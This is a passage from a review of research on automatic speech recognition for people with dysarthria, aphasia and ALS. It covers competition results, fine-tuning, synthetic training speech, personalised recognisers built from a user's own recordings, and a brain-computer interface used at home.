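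The same model had an error rate of 39.6% on the TORGO speakers, who have cerebral palsy or ALS. The three speakers with mild dysarthria averaged 8.6%, and the speaker with the most severe dysarthria reached 76.4%. Singh and colleagues call this a surprising degree of generalisation. But they don't report how unmodified Whisper does on the same recordings, so it's unclear whether the Parkinson's training helped these speakers, made no difference or made recognition worse. The two corpora also differ in severity, microphones and reading material, so the drop in performance between them can't be attributed to the condition alone.

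### The 2026 competition

The second competition largely corrected the overrepresentation of people with Parkinson's. Its two hidden test sets together contain speech from 66 people with ALS, 58 with cerebral palsy, 32 with Down syndrome, 24 who have had a stroke and only 13 with Parkinson's. Scores from the two years are therefore not comparable. The organisers also made character error rate the main measure because it matches human judgement more closely.

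The other new feature is a track for live transcription, where text must appear while the person is still talking. The Speech Accessibility Project hopes this will lead to systems fast enough to run on a user's own device. A $10,000 prize is split equally among all teams whose systems no rival beats on both speed and accuracy. There is exactly one winner among the systems that wait for the whole recording.

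There is no final ranking yet. The prizes depend on the second hidden test set, and *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reported in November that the organisers had not released those results. On the first hidden set, Nguyen and colleagues' best entry had a character error rate of 7.81% and a word error rate of 11.7%, against 15.26% and 21.5% for the official baseline. An entry by Muller and colleagues had a character error rate of 9.91%. Nguyen and colleagues used much the same method as the 2025 winners. They fine-tuned Parakeet, this time on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people, and averaged the resulting models.

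They also looked at who benefited, using 124 new speakers. To avoid flattering their own system, they sorted the speakers by how badly a different recogniser, Whisper, did on them. These are the character error rates on sentences that were not in the training data:

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
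| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

General progress in speech recognition had brought the largest proportional gains for the least atypical speech. Training on atypical speech most helps the people whom that progress helped least, as one would expect if a lack of suitable recordings had been limiting recognition of their speech. But nearly a third of the letters in their transcripts are still wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether such transcripts are usable.

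The gains also depend heavily on what people say. For new speakers, the fine-tuned model had an error rate of 2.58% on sentences that other people had spoken in the training data, and 6.42% on new ones. Before fine-tuning, Parakeet's error rate was higher on the familiar sentences (16.18% against 9.89%), so they were not easier in themselves. Fine-tuning removed 84% of the errors on familiar sentences and 35% on new ones. Familiar sentences tend to be short commands, and when the researchers matched recordings by length, the gap shrank but was still 4.89% against 8.32%.

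This is partly good news for voice assistants, because people often repeat commands like "turn on the light", but the second figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to write emails. The result also strengthens the suspicion that the model Moure and colleagues fine-tuned had partly learned its test sentences.

Transcribing live reduced accuracy only slightly. The team's later live entries ran on ordinary processors with error rates of about 8%, and the final text appeared roughly half a second after the recording ended. However, under the competition's rules, set out by the Speech Accessibility Project, this delay is measured from the known end of each recording. An entry can therefore do well without having to decide whether a silent speaker has finished, a decision that assistants often get wrong for people who stutter.

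Several changes that Nguyen and colleagues tried made no difference on average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. A team that tunes its system only for the overall score would not notice this. The prize depends on overall accuracy and speed, so it gives teams no particular reason to check. A separate award for performance for the worst-served speakers would give them a reason.

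### Fine-tuning on aphasic speech

*AS-ASR* reports that fine-tuning lowered errors on aphasic speech by "over 30%". The word error rate fell from 75.5% to 45.4%, a drop of 30 percentage points and a relative reduction of 40%. Performance on typical speech stayed the same.

This result is hard to interpret because the team trained the recogniser on transcripts that GPT-4 had rewritten in standard English. In the paper's illustration, "Cuh... I... brown..water" becomes "I want a coffee". If the test transcripts were rewritten in the same way, a recogniser that transcribed the speech exactly would be marked wrong on most of that sentence, and part of unmodified Whisper's 75.5% error rate would come from accurate transcription. The speakers could not confirm GPT-4's guesses. The paper also does not mention keeping the training and test speakers separate.

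*When Whisper Listens to Aphasia*, by Sanguedolce, Brook and colleagues, reports a cleaner test. They fine-tuned Whisper on less than six hours of British stroke survivors describing a picture, with transcripts that kept the speakers' own words. For the medium-sized model, the word error rate on new speakers fell from 25.6% to 14.7%. On AphasiaBank, a mostly American collection they had not used for training, it fell from 35.8% to 21.5%. The improvement carried over to other accents and tasks, so the model had learned more than one picture's vocabulary. However, the smallest model got slightly worse on AphasiaBank, where its error rate rose from 40.3% to 42.9%.

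The 14.7% figure probably understates the model's error rate. The unseen speakers were easier than those in the validation set, where the fine-tuned model had an error rate of 25.9%, and the team had thrown out every clip shorter than three seconds. In *Latent representation encoding and multimodal biomarkers for post-stroke speech assessment*, Sanguedolce and Gruia (2025) trained on about nine hours of speech and joined short clips together instead of discarding them. Their fine-tuned model had an error rate of 21.9%, half that of unmodified Whisper on the same test. This rate is higher than 14.7%, despite the additional training data, because the later test was harder.

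A recogniser that works well on continuous speech can fail on single words. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested recognisers on people naming pictures one at a time. Even for healthy speakers, the medium-sized Whisper had an error rate of 91% before fine-tuning, compared with about 3% on ordinary continuous speech. It would therefore fail on a stroke survivor's single-word answers for a reason that has little to do with the stroke. After fine-tuning on both healthy speakers and patients, the best error rate for patients was 26%.

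### Training on synthetic speech

Researchers have also tried synthesising atypical speech instead of recording more of it. One method trains a speech generator on dysarthric recordings and uses it to turn new sentences into speech. Another, voice conversion, changes the voice in an existing recording.

Some results with synthetic speech are encouraging. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) compared real and synthetic training speech on TORGO. Real speech gave the lowest error rates, but synthetic speech came fairly close, and supplementing the real recordings with a fifth as much synthetic speech helped all four test speakers. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) found that synthetic speech was not enough to train a recogniser from scratch, but that a little real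 speech combined with a lot of synthetic speech worked better than the real speech alone.

A recogniser trained on synthetic speech can make far more errors on real speakers than on speech like its training data. Muller and colleagues tested a Mandarin recogniser trained partly on synthetic speech. Its character error rate was 4.72% on new speech from the same generator and about seven times as high on real people with dysarthria. The last stage of training, which introduced the generated speech, cut errors on synthetic recordings by 3.28 percentage points but barely changed errors on real ones (0.11 points higher). With only seven real speakers, the test could have missed a change of up to 1.5 points. The study also didn't include a version trained without any synthetic speech, so it can't show whether such speech helps.

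In an experiment by Mokgosi, Dadgar and colleagues, synthetic speech cut the word error rate on TORGO from 60% to 17%. The rate on other datasets was between 96% and 469%, so a developer who tested only on TORGO would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved.

One likely reason is that speech generators learn mostly from typical speech. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) warns that the generators may smooth away the unusual pauses, rhythm and voice quality that a recogniser needs to learn. Closer imitation may not be enough, though. In *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026), a study of Mandarin speakers who stutter, the synthetic speech's closeness to real speech did not by itself determine how useful it was. More varied synthetic speech brought extra gains when real recordings were also available.

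A generator can produce new sentences in voices like those it was trained on, but it has no information about how an unrecorded person with a rare disorder speaks. Synthetic speech might therefore narrow the gap between familiar and new sentences more than the gap between familiar and unfamiliar disorders. None of these studies tests this directly. A fairly easy test would be to train recognisers with and without generated sentences and compare them on the same new speakers. On the picture-naming task, at least, models trained on real speech from healthy people and patients did better than those trained on synthetic speech.

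### Gains in a commercial service

Most people depend on the speech recognisers that Amazon, Apple, Google or Microsoft put into their products, rather than on competition entries, and Microsoft has reported a result for its own recogniser. According to the Speech Accessibility Project, training on the project's recordings improved the accuracy of Microsoft's Azure speech service on non-standard English by 18 to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability. Microsoft also ran its usual tests to make sure that accuracy on typical speech did not fall, and began to offer the improved version to companies that build on its service. It was the first result that the project's leader, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, had heard of from a company testing on production data.

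This is the best evidence that retraining reaches real products, but users can't tell from it what to expect. The announcement gives no error rates and doesn't identify which disabilities had the 18% and 60% gains. If the percentages are reductions in errors, a 60% gain could take a mildly affected speaker from 10 wrong words in a hundred to 4, while an 18% gain could take a severely affected speaker from 50 to 41, which is still too many to dictate a letter. Microsoft could clear this up by publishing error rates before and after the change for each condition and level of severity.

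## Adapting a recogniser to one person

For some people, even the best shared model makes too many errors to be useful. Developers can instead fine-tune a recogniser on recordings of one person. This personalised model doesn't have to work for anyone else, so it can learn that this speaker's "poon" means "spoon".

### How personalisation works

In Google's method, as Tomanek and MacDonald describe it, the speaker first reads phrases from a screen. The developers set aside about a tenth of the recordings for testing and check that no test phrase appears in the training set. They then take a recogniser already trained on a large, varied collection of typical speech and train it further on the remaining recordings. As it trains, software blanks out random patches of each recording's spectrogram (a chart of its sound frequencies over time), which stops the model from relying on one detail of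 a recording. Finally, the developers compare errors on the test phrases before and after this further training.

They also have to choose which parts of the recogniser to change. The encoder in Google's recogniser has eight layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. The best results came from updating the five layers nearest the sound and leaving the other three and the decoder unchanged. This makes sense for dysarthria, because the patterns the decoder has learned about which words go together still apply, and retraining it on a few hundred sentences may only bias it towards those sentences.

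Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, tested this choice with a small version of Whisper and the eight dysarthric speakers in TORGO. These are the average word error rates:

| Part of the model updated | Trained on the speaker's own recordings | Trained on other dysarthric speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 70.9% |
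| Encoder only | 36.5% | 49.3% |
| Decoder only | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| Both | 36.6% | 58.2% |

Updating the encoder alone worked as well as updating the whole model when the recordings came from the speaker. Updating the decoder too made the results about 9 percentage points worse when the recordings came from other people. Updating only the encoder may not suit aphasia, which affects the choice and order of words as well as the sounds.

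Whisper large-v3 contains about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and changing them all takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method. It leaves each original grid of numbers $W$ as it is and adds a correction made from two much thinner grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ would have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Condado and Lobo used LoRA to personalise Whisper on a desktop Mac, without sending any recordings to a company.

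LoRA can be less accurate than full fine-tuning. Huber and colleagues tried both methods on the German speaker for whom unadapted Whisper had an error rate of 128.4%. With the same recordings, LoRA's error rate was 15 to 39% higher in relative terms. They suggest that LoRA's correction was too small to capture speech so different from what Whisper had learned. Condado's speech was much closer to what it had learned, since unadapted Whisper already got about 70% of his words right. But he and Lobo didn't try full fine-tuning, so it might have worked better for him too.

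### Google's results with hundreds of speakers

In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, Green, MacDonald and colleagues (2021) personalised models for 432 people who had each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The personalised models had a word error rate of 4.6%, compared with 31% for models built for typical speech. Tomanek and MacDonald report that the median error rate on home-automation commands fell from about 89% to 13% for people with severe impairments.

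A shared model trained on atypical speech, like the one that Tobin and colleagues later built at Google, would have come closer.

The personalised models also made fewer errors than three speech professionals, who transcribed 30 recordings from each person. The models' advantage was greatest for the most severely affected speakers. The professionals knew about speech disorders but had presumably had far less practice with each voice than the models, which had typically trained on about two hours of it. A listener used to the voice, such as a husband or wife, might have done better. Still, the result agrees with the study of one Dutch speaker, in which fine-tuned recognisers beat human listeners.

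Personalisation worked least well for people with severe impairments, and dysarthria from cerebral palsy was particularly difficult. Some people with mild impairments also had surprisingly high error rates. They had made fewer and noisier recordings than the people with the best results, so a better microphone and more phrases might have been enough to bring their error rates down.

### How much a person needs to record

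In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) measured how many recordings it takes to make a useful model. For 195 people who had each recorded more than 1,000 phrases, they trained models on random selections of 10 to 250 of each person's phrases. Their target for home automation was a word error rate of 15%, at which Google's assistant still got about one command in five wrong.

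Without personalisation, 35% of the speakers reached the target. With 50 phrases, or three to four minutes of speech, 63% did, and with 250 phrases, or about 18 minutes, 79% did. The results depended heavily on severity:

| Severity | Speakers | No recordings | 10 phrases | 50 phrases | 250 phrases | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 69 | 45% | 78% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 62 | 10% | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
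| Severe | 49 | 10% | 8% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

The last column represents a median of 1,788 phrases, or just over two hours of speech. Raters considered the other 15 speakers' speech typical, and all 15 reached the target without recording anything. Leaving them out lowers the 79% to about 77%.

A severely affected person who recorded 250 phrases had about the same chance of a usable recogniser as a mildly affected person who recorded none. For longer, conversational phrases, where the target was an error rate of 20%, extra recordings helped severely affected speakers even less. In a comparison of only 23 such speakers, 48% reached the target with 250 phrases and 52% with all their phrases.

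Recording 18 minutes of speech takes much longer than 18 minutes, because the speaker has to start and stop each recording and move to the next prompt. Tobin and Tomanek cite a figure of four to seven hours for 1,500 phrases. At that rate, 250 phrases take 40 to 70 minutes and 1,788 take roughly five to eight hours. The people who need the most recordings are often those who find speaking and pressing buttons most tiring. The study probably also understates how hard personalisation is, because everyone in it had managed over 1,000 phrases. People who have to give up after 50 may differ in other ways.

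Training a recogniser on just 50 phrases from one person can make it much better at understanding that person's simple commands. In *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech*, Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues (2021) trained models for 100 people on 50 short phrases each, with a method that runs on the user's own device. Word errors fell by a median of 71%. On a home-automation system, the median share of commands that succeeded rose from 40% to 81%. Because the training happens on the device, people also don't have to send a company hours of speech that could reveal an illness.

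### Learning from other speakers first

Recordings from other people can reduce the amount that each new user has to supply. Raja and colleagues trained Whisper first on other TORGO speakers and then on the person who would use it. They report that this cut the average error rate from 71% to 32%. The 32% is too favourable because it counts, for each person, only the one of several starting models that gave the best final result. Each starting model was trained on a different set of other speakers, and a new user would not know in advance which to choose. Averaged over all the starting models, the error rate was 36.5%, the same as for models trained only on the person's own recordings.

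A model first trained on other dysarthric speakers needed fewer recordings of the new person. It reached an error rate of 36.4% with 128 recordings, while a model that started from typical speech had a rate of 37.0% with up to 256. Halving the recording time matters to someone who tires quickly, but the size of the reduction is uncertain with only eight speakers.

The averages also give a rough idea of how much dysarthric speakers have in common. Training only on other speakers reduced the error rate by about 22 percentage points, and adding the person's own recordings reduced it by another 13. So nearly two-thirds of the improvement was available without recording the person. The results varied by speaker. For the speaker with the lowest error rate, training on the others raised the rate from 7.1% to 9.8%, perhaps because most of the others had much more severe dysarthria.

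Nguyen and colleagues suggest that personal recordings could also improve their shared model from the 2026 competition, though they haven't tested this. That model was trained on speech from over 1,100 people, compared with about six for each TORGO model. It might therefore need even fewer recordings from a new user, or its training might already cover most of what those recordings could add.

### Personal recognisers in daily use

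In a 2026 project by Huber and colleagues, a German speaker with dysarthria from a brain disease read fairy tales aloud at home for a total of 92 hours. The speaker said that recording took a lot of effort and long breaks, and would have been impossible anywhere else. Training Whisper on only 1.4 hours of this speech brought most of the benefit, cutting its error rate on other fairy-tale passages to 15.8%. The rate fell to 10.7% with 22.5 hours and to 9.7% with all the recordings.

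Accuracy on everyday speech improved more slowly as training data was added. The team put a personalised model into a phone app that has one large button, shows the transcript and can read it aloud. The speaker could correct the transcript and send it back, which produced 8.8 hours of recordings from daily life. The model trained on 1.4 hours had an error rate of 38.0% on these recordings, more than twice its rate on fairy tales. The rate was 16.1% with 22.5 hours of training data and 7.8% with all the read speech. The last figure may be slightly too low, because the reference text for each clip began as the output of a similar model and kept any mistakes the speaker overlooked.

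Qwen3-ASR did slightly better than Whisper in Moure and colleagues' test of unadapted systems, but it did worse here. Its error rate was still 14 to 16% after training on all the recordings. The recogniser that works best without adaptation may therefore not be the best one to personalise.

Condado recorded 765 training sentences in European Portuguese, about three hours and 20 minutes of speech. Lobo wrote 100 other sentences for the test without seeing the training set, and Condado recorded them on a different day. The word error rate on the test fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado then built AVoz, an app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice after about two seconds. He uses it to order coffee and to explain research ideas to colleagues who can't understand him. The app works noticeably worse in noisy places.

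Condado and Lobo argue that word error rate exaggerates the problem for an app that reads the recognised text aloud. If Condado says "I want ice cream" and the recogniser writes "I want I scream", two words are wrong, but the listener hears the right sentence. Listeners can also often work out a slightly wrong word from context, and Condado hears the output and can repeat it. The argument holds here but not for a dictated email, and Condado and Lobo note that translating the text into another language would expose the hidden errors.

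*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder case. A Czech teenager with paralysed arms and legs has severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe, and communicates partly by typing on a phone with their nose. Whisper large-v3 got none of the teenager's words right.

Reading sentences aloud for the training set gave the teenager "a sense of futility", so the researchers wrote dialogues about the teenager's interests, such as space travel. A synthetic voice played one character, and the teenager repeated the other character's lines. These sessions produced nearly twice as many words as the reading sessions. Altogether, the researchers collected almost 38 hours of speech.

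| Task | Character error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue | 94% | 43% |
| Answering questions | 88% | 45% |
| Free conversation | 153% | 64% |

The system still fails by the usual standards, but the teenager said that it "really understands me... essentially most of the time", except for the names of rockets. Some errors are harmless spelling mistakes, since Czech has letters that sound alike. Human listeners did worse than the system on isolated clips of one to three words. Its character error rate was 57%, compared with an average of 71% for four of the teenager's assistants and 118% for strangers. The assistants would do better in person, where they can watch the teenager's lips and ask questions. We can't tell how often the system conveys the right meaning from the praise of one user who spent 137 sessions helping to build it.

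Several of the gains came from design choices. Standard speech-detection software often missed the teenager's weak voice, and using it instead of the custom detector raised the error rate by about a quarter or more. Leaving out recordings made through the phone that would run the app raised the error rate by about a third.

*Patient-Specific Residual-Error Modeling in Personalized Mandarin Dysarthric ASR* (Ding, Wu and Luo, 2026) found that the errors left after personalisation followed a pattern specific to the patient for seven of eight people. It also tested a program trained to correct the transcripts. Training the program on the patient's own error pattern produced nearly five times as many exact repairs as training it on everyone's errors, but also made it change more correct words, which cancelled out the benefit.

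### Conversation and changing speech

Most of these models were trained on people reading prompts aloud rather than having a conversation. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Conversational Speech in Individuals With Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of speech in 27 people. Across personalised and unadapted models, the median error rate was 14.6% for reading and 36.1% for conversation. Personalisation lowered errors overall but did not remove this gap.

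Background noise was about the same in both, so it probably wasn't the main reason. In conversation, people used longer and more varied sentences and pronounced words less precisely. Their models had also trained on an average of 3,245 read phrases but only 180 pieces of conversation. In a pilot with eight of the participants, adding conversation to the training data notably improved accuracy. Conversation is harder to collect because somebody has to transcribe it. An app that saves the user's corrections, like the German one, collects transcripts during everyday use, provided the recogniser is already good enough to be worth using.

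The study excluded people whose speech had got worse during the recordings, as often happens with progressive diseases. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) covers four people with ALS whose speech had declined. One went from mildly to profoundly impaired in about a year. Models trained on their early recordings became less accurate as their speech changed. For one person, the personalised model ended up almost as inaccurate as an unadapted one, and a shared model trained on other people's atypical speech did slightly better.

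For two of the four, the researchers had enough recordings to test whether recent ones would help. They kept the number of training phrases fixed (400 for one person and 100 for the other) and tested the models on speech from the most severe stage. Replacing half of the early recordings with recent ones lowered the error rate by 14 to 32 percentage points for one person and 10 to 15 for the other (95% confidence intervals). Using only recent recordings lowered it further.

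Recording a lot of speech soon after diagnosis is therefore unlikely to keep a recogniser working later. People with ALS need to keep recording as speaking becomes harder, or use a shared model instead. The evidence comes from very few people, and error rates remained high even with the newest recordings.

### Consumer products

Some personalisation has reached the public. In 2021 Google began testing Project Relate, an Android app that builds a personal recogniser from 500 recorded phrases. The company Voiceitt sells a recogniser that users train on their own speech. In 2024 Apple introduced Vocal Shortcuts for iPhones and iPads. The user picks a phrase, records it a few times and chooses the action it triggers. This works for a fixed set of actions, much like the 45 phrases in The Boston Home's email program, but it can't transcribe a new sentence. Listen for Atypical Speech, a setting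 Apple introduced the same year, is meant to improve recognition more generally.

Google has also released a free toolkit for recording phrases and fine-tuning an open model. Condado and Lobo point out that it is aimed at developers and runs on Google's cloud services by default. They have published their own instructions for training a model at home, but Condado is a computer scientist, and nobody has yet shown that a family without his skills can follow them.

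### A recogniser that uses brain signals

All these systems need a speaker whose words still sound different from one another. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who communicated at fewer than seven words a minute with either a head mouse or practised interpreters, now uses a system that doesn't depend on sound. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids, with 256 electrodes in total, in the part of his brain that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he used them at home for nearly two years.

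When Harrell tries to speak, a neural network converts the electrical activity into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, updating them every 80 milliseconds. Language models then find the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The text appears on a screen, and the system can read it aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles his voice before the illness. The system is a personalised recogniser that takes electrical activity instead of sound as its input, and it keeps learning in the background as he talks. Sentences he marks as correct become training data for later versions, so ordinary conversation replaces most of the recording sessions.

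He used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, totalling 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. At that rate, he spent about 580 hours talking. The 3,800 hours include time when the system was on but idle, and also seem to include roughly 300 hours from the early months, when a research assistant had to be present. After the trial's rules changed to let his carers connect the equipment, he used it on 364 of 397 days. He could also move a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, and he kept a full-time job during the study.

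Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct after any corrections. The system got 53% completely right without correction, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct. He marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and he often ran several sentences together, which made perfect results less likely. When he repeated sentences from a screen, more than 99% of the words were right. Accuracy was lower in free conversation, as it is for recognisers that use sound.

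Over time he stopped trying to make sound and only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests, an earlier version of the system correctly recognised 96.5% of words in silent speech and over 99% in voiced speech.

Harrell's brain activity contained words that strangers could not hear in his voice. More recordings of typical speech could not have supplied that information. Card and colleagues compared the implant with his head mouse and interpreters, not with a recogniser trained on his own voice, so it is unknown whether such a recogniser could have recovered much of that information.

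In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell writes that no longer being able to sing to his two-year-old daughter "gutted" him most. She is now seven, and he can read to her and help with problems at school. He still relies on his wife to clean the skin around the sockets on his head, plug in the cables and start the computers, and he can't take the system out of the house. He wants it to be portable and wireless, and to produce speech without first writing text. Card and colleagues don't yet know whether it would work as well for anyone else.
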